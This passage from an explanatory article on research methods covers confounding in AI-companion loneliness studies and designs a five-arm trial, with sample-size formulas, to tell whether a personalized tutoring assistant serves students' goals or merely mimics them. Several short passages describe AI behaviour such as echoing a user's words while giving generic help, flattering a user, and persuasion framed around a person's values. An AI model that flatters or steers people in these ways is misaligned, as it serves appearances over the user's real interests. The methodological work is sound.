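The association was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively or disclosed more to them, but only when the analysis used people's stated main purpose. Overall, more intensive use went with *higher* well-being in the survey. That isn't good evidence of a benefit either, because the intensity scale includes questions about people's emotional connection to their chatbots, and happier people may report a stronger connection.

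Zhang and colleagues say they can't establish what caused what. Lonely people may look for companionship, which can make comparisons between users and non-users misleading. Suppose 100 lonely people rate their well-being at 4 and 100 others rate theirs at 5. Thirty of the lonely people and ten of the others start using a companion, which has no effect on anyone's well-being. The users then average 4.25 and the non-users 4.56, so the companion looks harmful. Even if it had raised every user's well-being by 0.2, the users would still average less, at 4.45.

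The data give some reason to suspect this. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. When the analysis accounted for the size of people's social networks, but not for intensity of use, the association was −0.22 instead of −0.48. The title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* therefore suggests more than the study can support. In the four-week randomized trial, friendlier models had no measurable effect on emotional health, although most participants hadn't sought a companion.

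Following people over time helps establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which suggests that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that using them for company may then make it worse. Another approach is to find a comparison group in existing records, as *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does with social media data. Such methods can account for recorded differences between people, such as how lonely they were at the start. They have more trouble with an unrecorded divorce or bereavement, which could lead someone to a chatbot and later leave them lonelier, whatever the chatbot said.

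## How to design a study that can tell the difference

Random assignment spreads unrecorded events, such as a divorce or bereavement, evenly across the groups on average. But a trial still won't separate service from mimicry if researchers choose badly what to vary and what to measure. For example, a university could run a one-term trial to find out whether a personalized assistant would serve the students in its first statistics course, including the one with the flour problem.

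### Recording goals before the assistant can change them

In the first week, each student writes a note about what she wants from an assistant and how she would judge it at the end of term. Most students might choose what they can do alone in the exam. Someone who already knows the material and only needs the credit might choose hours saved on coursework. For the next two weeks, everyone uses a generic assistant that offers both hints and finished answers, then takes a quiz without it. Students can revise their notes after seeing their marks, and the researchers keep both versions. Only then do they assign students to groups. By this point they also have samples of each student's writing and a log of the help she chose. (If she chooses some of that help a day ahead, when it is less tempting, they have a further check on the note.)

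A written record matters because people can be unreliable about their own earlier preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and explain why. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had turned down. A student presumably cares more about her own goals than about a stranger's question, so she might notice more often. But asking her in December whether the assistant gave her what she wanted in September can't replace a record of her goals made at the time.

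The trial also needs students whose goals differ. If they all want to learn, a tutor that gives everyone hints may do as well as one that has their notes. Research on learning styles, which tests whether "visual" students learn best from pictures, "auditory" students from speech, and so on, has had a similar problem. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) pooled 21 studies and found that matching lessons to styles improved learning by 0.31 standard deviations on average. But matching helped at least two of the styles on only 26% of the outcome measures. An average gain from matching can arise because one kind of lesson is better for everybody. A crossover, in which each group does best with the help meant for it, is better evidence. In this trial, students who want to learn should score higher with help fitted to that goal, and students who want to save time should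 save more of it with help fitted to theirs.

### Requests on which the targets disagree

Ordinary requests rarely distinguish the models, so the researchers have to plan some of the coursework. To separate habits, stated wishes and goals, they include practice problems, problems due in ten minutes on methods students have mastered, and problems on which three hints have failed. In the last case, following the student's note would mean giving a fourth hint, but she would learn more from seeing the step. The researchers also include an email to the lecturer, where copying the student's style is useful, and a few definitions, where the right answer is the same for every target, to check that no version is worse at statistics.

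Coders who don't know which version wrote a reply then label it as a hint, a worked step or a finished answer. The labels show what each model tracks, and the later outcomes show whether this helped the student.

If the versions give different help on only a third of the work, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations might shrink to 0.1. The trial would then need nine times as many students, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

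### Five versions of the assistant

All five groups use the same underlying model, with different information in the prompt:

- The **generic** version has no information about the student.
- The **style-only** version has samples of her writing and an instruction to match them.
- The **past-choices** version has the log of the help she picked.
- The **stated-goals** version has her note.
- The **swapped-profile** version has another student's note, presented as hers.

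The last two versions get the same instructions, including a rule against quoting the note. Without that rule, a student who wants to learn might read "since you just need the credit" and realize something is wrong.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Style only against generic | The effect of sounding like the student |
| Past choices against generic | The effect of following her habits |
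| Stated goals against past choices | Whether her goals or her habits are the better guide |
| Stated goals against generic | The whole effect of personalizing on goals, including any effect of seeming personal |
| Stated goals against swapped profile | The effect of having her goals and not someone else's |
| Swapped profile against generic | The effect of seeming personal, combined with any harm from the wrong goals |

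Some evidence suggests that style and content need separate groups. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. Matching the AI's manner to a participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. The share of participants who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2% when the AI framed the same arguments around their circumstances and values. If style and content had varied together, researchers could have mistaken an effect of content for an effect of style.

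The comparison between choices and goals has a precedent in news recommendations. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, trained one algorithm to predict which article a person would actually want to read and another to predict which she would ideally want to read. They compared the two among 2,504 people for whom the algorithms disagreed. 52% chose to read the article they were predicted to actually want when offered it, compared with 40% for the ideal one. People enjoyed the ideal article less, but it left them feeling better off (3.91 against 3.20 on a seven-point scale). They gave that rating right after reading, so it doesn't measure a later result, as an exam would.

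### What the swapped profile catches

People can feel that advice is personal when it isn't. In *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (2021), an app offered users random picks from a list of popular activities, and some users believed the picks were personalized. This belief can also change how people feel. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) exposed 85 people to painful heat and used a sham machine that supposedly relieved it. Reported pain fell by 11% among people who thought the researchers had adjusted the machine to their genes and physiology, and by 3% among the others.

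A generic control group doesn't remove this effect, because its members don't get help that looks personal. Trials of neurofeedback, in which people try to change their brain activity while watching a display of it, use a better control called a yoked sham. As *A protocol for MIndfulness-based Neurofeedback to augment DBT psychotherapy* explains, control participants see a recording of somebody else's feedback. They get as much encouragement as the treated group, but it has nothing to do with their own brains. The precaution is worthwhile, since sham neurofeedback worked as well as the real kind for insomnia in a study cited by *A Guide to Literature Informed Decisions*. A swapped profile does the same job in the statistics trial. It keeps the instructions, the amount of text and the air of personal attention, and changes whose goals the model has. (The APM benchmark could assign preferences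 at random, but researchers can't do that with a real student's goals.)

LLM judges need this control too. In *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a judge with no profile preferred the generic reply to the personalized one 62.5% of the time, which fell to 54.8% when the judge had the user's profile. Scrambling the profile removed only 57% of that drop, so the other 43% seems to have come from giving the judge any profile at all.

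The swap has its own weakness, because a wrong profile can do harm and make personalization look more useful than it is. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort news articles into categories using a journalist's earlier articles. Swapping in a random person's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but the journalist's own history gave only 2.3 points more than a model trained with no history. Most of the 10.1-point gap therefore came from the damage done by the wrong history.

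Much of that damage came from the change in subject matter. A list of the articles' categories, with no text, reproduced 86% of the gap between a person's own history and a random one. When Romanova and colleagues assembled substitute histories that matched the person's own in category and content, the gap fell to 0.9 points. In the statistics trial, then, the donor of a swapped note should be a student in the same course with a similar quiz mark, a note of similar length and a different goal. If 70% of students want to learn and the researchers pick donors at random, 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of students will get a note with the same goal as their own, and the swap will change little.

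The trial also needs the generic group, as an experiment on political persuasion shows. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages using a reader's real attributes, false ones or none. The messages shifted opinion by 4.8 percentage points with real attributes, 3.1 with false ones and 6.2 with none. The gap between real and false attributes was not statistically significant. Even if it had been, it would not have shown that targeting helped, because the untargeted messages did at least as well as the targeted ones.

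### Measuring the outcome three times

Students first rate the help when they receive it, answering separate questions about whether it sounded like them, whether it was useful and whether they would choose it again. *Less Is Personal* (2026) separates style from task quality in this way so that raters don't confuse the two.

For the second measurement, students look at the earlier help again after a marked quiz and rate it. The third is an exam without the assistant, followed by a shorter retest some weeks later. The markers shouldn't know which group a student was in. The researchers also record hours spent on coursework, because some students chose to be judged by that.

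Like the Turkish school trial, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that work done with AI could be a poor guide to learning. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students who let AI do the writing submitted essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than the control group's. These students were a small, self-selected group, only 9% of those who used AI. Across everyone offered AI, test scores were 0.28 standard deviations higher straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, so the delay before testing matters too.

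### Patterns that would separate mimicry, habit and service

Putting a student's goals in the prompt doesn't guarantee the model will serve those goals. It might echo the wording of her note while giving generic help, or hand over finished answers whenever she asks. The table shows the results to expect in each case for students in the stated-goals group who want to learn. The first three columns are comparisons with the generic group.

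| Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | Unaided exam | Exam, against swapped profile | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or higher | Same | Same | Same | Mimicry |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | Same | Habit-following |
| Any | Higher | Higher | Higher | Service |
| Any | Higher | Higher | Same | **Ambiguous:** better teaching for everyone, or donors too similar |
| Any | Any | Same | Higher | **Ambiguous:** harm from the wrong note, or a benefit too small to detect |
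| Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher | **Ambiguous:** useful help she disliked, or a goal she has dropped |
| Higher | Higher | Same | Same | **Ambiguous:** a benefit the exam misses, or flattery she hasn't seen through |

The style-only and past-choices groups are a check on the top two rows. The stated-goals model's results should resemble the style-only group's if it is merely mimicking the user, and the past-choices group's if it is following the user's habits. The labelled replies also help, because a model that gives finished answers regardless of what's in the note isn't using the note.

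Results from students who want to save time can't distinguish a model that follows their habits from one that serves them, because finished answers do both. The trial includes these students for the crossover, in which they should spend fewer hours on coursework with their own notes than with a learner's note, and still pass.

When everyone seems to benefit, it is also useful to compare the personalized model with the single kind of help that works best for the whole class, such as a tutor that gives everyone hints. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) makes this comparison using ratings of jokes. Choosing a joke for each person beat giving everyone the most popular one by 0.134 points out of 5. The gain was clearly real, but a company might reasonably decide it was too small to justify collecting the data.

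A developer testing its own assistant could put it in place of the stated-goals version and swap its memories for the fifth group.

### How many students it takes

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

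For a rise from one percentage to another, written as proportions p₁ and p₂, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a rise in advice-following like the one in the UK trial, from 73.6% to 77.7%, requires about 1,700 people per group (7.85 × (0.194 + 0.173) / 0.041²).

| Effect to detect | Students per group | Students in five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 73.6% to 77.7% | 1,700 | 8,500 |
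| d = 0.1 | 1,570 | 7,850 |
| d = 0.15 | 700 | 3,500 |
| d = 0.3 | 175 | 875 |

The bottom row is tempting but probably too optimistic. In the 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, and personalization is only one part of what an AI tutor does. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, offer a closer guide. They gave pupils at ten high schools in Taipei the same chatbot for a five-month Python course. Half of the pupils worked through a fixed sequence of problems, and an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the others. The personalized group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. (A yoked control, in which pupils got a sequence chosen for a classmate, would have shown how much of this came from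 fitting the problems to the individual.)

Adjusting for the early quiz reduces the number of students the trial needs. If quiz and exam marks correlate at 0.7, the adjustment multiplies that number by 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, which cuts 700 students per group to about 360. Testing three main comparisons instead of one, with a standard correction for the added risk of false positives, raises the number by about a third. The researchers should name those comparisons before they see any results.

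### Showing that something makes no difference

The claim that a style-only model teaches nothing extra needs a different test, called an equivalence test. Researchers first decide what difference would be too small to matter. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 15, they might ignore any difference under 1.5 marks, or 0.1 standard deviations. They can then claim equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1 standard deviations.

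Suppose the style-only group scores 0.02 standard deviations above the generic group. With 175 students in each group, the confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.20, so the difference isn't significant, but an effect large enough to matter is still possible. With 1,710 in each, the interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.08, which is narrow enough to rule out such an effect. A trial needs roughly that many students per group for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true difference is zero.

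### What can go wrong

Different versions may give answers of different lengths. Hong and colleagues found that the more an assistant shortened its replies when given a profile, the less their judge preferred those replies (a correlation of 0.96, though across only seven assistants). Giving the style-only and generic versions the same length limit would make their ratings easier to compare. But a hint is naturally shorter than a finished answer, so making hints and finished answers equally long would change the help they give.

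Dropout is a more serious problem. Chung and colleagues enrolled 1,047 pupils but analysed only 770, because some left and the researchers excluded others, for example for suspected cheating. At that rate, a study must start with about 950 students per group to finish with 700. Dropout also biases the results if the versions drive away different kinds of students. Suppose hints have no effect, and a group of 100 contains 50 keen students who score 70 and 50 others who score 50. If 30 of the others quit before the exam because the hints annoy them, the group's average rises from 60 to about 64. Chung and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their groups. The statistics trial can largely avoid the problem by using the course's own exam, which students sit whether or not they still use the assistant, and by counting everyone in their original group.

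Some students will change their goals for good reasons, such as switching to a degree that requires no statistics. The researchers can ask students to write a new note and explain their reasons halfway through and at the end, then report results by both the original and the final goals. If many more students give up on learning in the past-choices group than in the generic group, the assistant probably influenced them.

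An average gain can also hide students who were worse off. If 70 students gain 4 marks each and 30 lose 5, the average still rises by 1.3. Hong and colleagues' judge preferred personalized replies in 62.8% of comparisons for users who often gave feedback, both positive and negative, but in only 38.1% for users who rarely gave any. The researchers should decide in advance which few groups to examine, such as students with low quiz marks, and compare how many students fail the exam under each version. Looking for the individuals who lost out is less reliable. In Romanova and colleagues' study, which had about five test items per person, a tenth of the people appeared to account for half of the total effect, but chance produced nearly the same concentration when every person had the same underlying effect.

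The swapped profile raises problems of privacy and consent. A note might contain a diagnosis or a family problem, and the model could reveal it to a classmate. Donors should therefore come from an earlier year and agree to the use of their notes, and the researchers should remove identifying details. They could also combine several people's notes, much as Romanova and colleagues built histories from several users. Before students join, they need to know that their assistant may work from someone else's goals, which could give them worse help for a term. The researchers should stop the trial early if students with swapped profiles fall behind by an amount set in advance, and explain the study fully to everyone at the end.

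### A cheaper version

A team that can't spend a school term on the study can start without participants. It can run 40 of the planned requests twice, once with a note from a student who wants to learn and once with a note from a student who wants to save time. If coders find the same mix of hints and finished answers under both notes, the model isn't acting on the student's goal, and the team can fix that before recruiting anyone. The team should also check whether the model still gives hints when a problem is due in ten minutes.

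If the help does change, the next step is a study with two sessions a week apart. Separate groups would need to be large. Contractor and Reyes's gain of 0.21 after a week was not quite significant with 211 students, and detecting an effect of that size reliably takes about 360 per group. It is cheaper for each student to learn three short topics, one with the generic version, one with her own note and one with a swapped note, in random order. A week later, she takes an unaided test on all three. If her scores on different topics have a correlation of r, the total number of students needed is about

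n = 15.7(1 − r) / d².

With r = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the study needs just under 90 students if each uses all three versions, compared with 525 if they are split into three separate groups. What a student learns from one version may carry over to the next topic, so the topics should have little in common. The short study also can't show whether getting finished answers for a whole term would change what a student wants.
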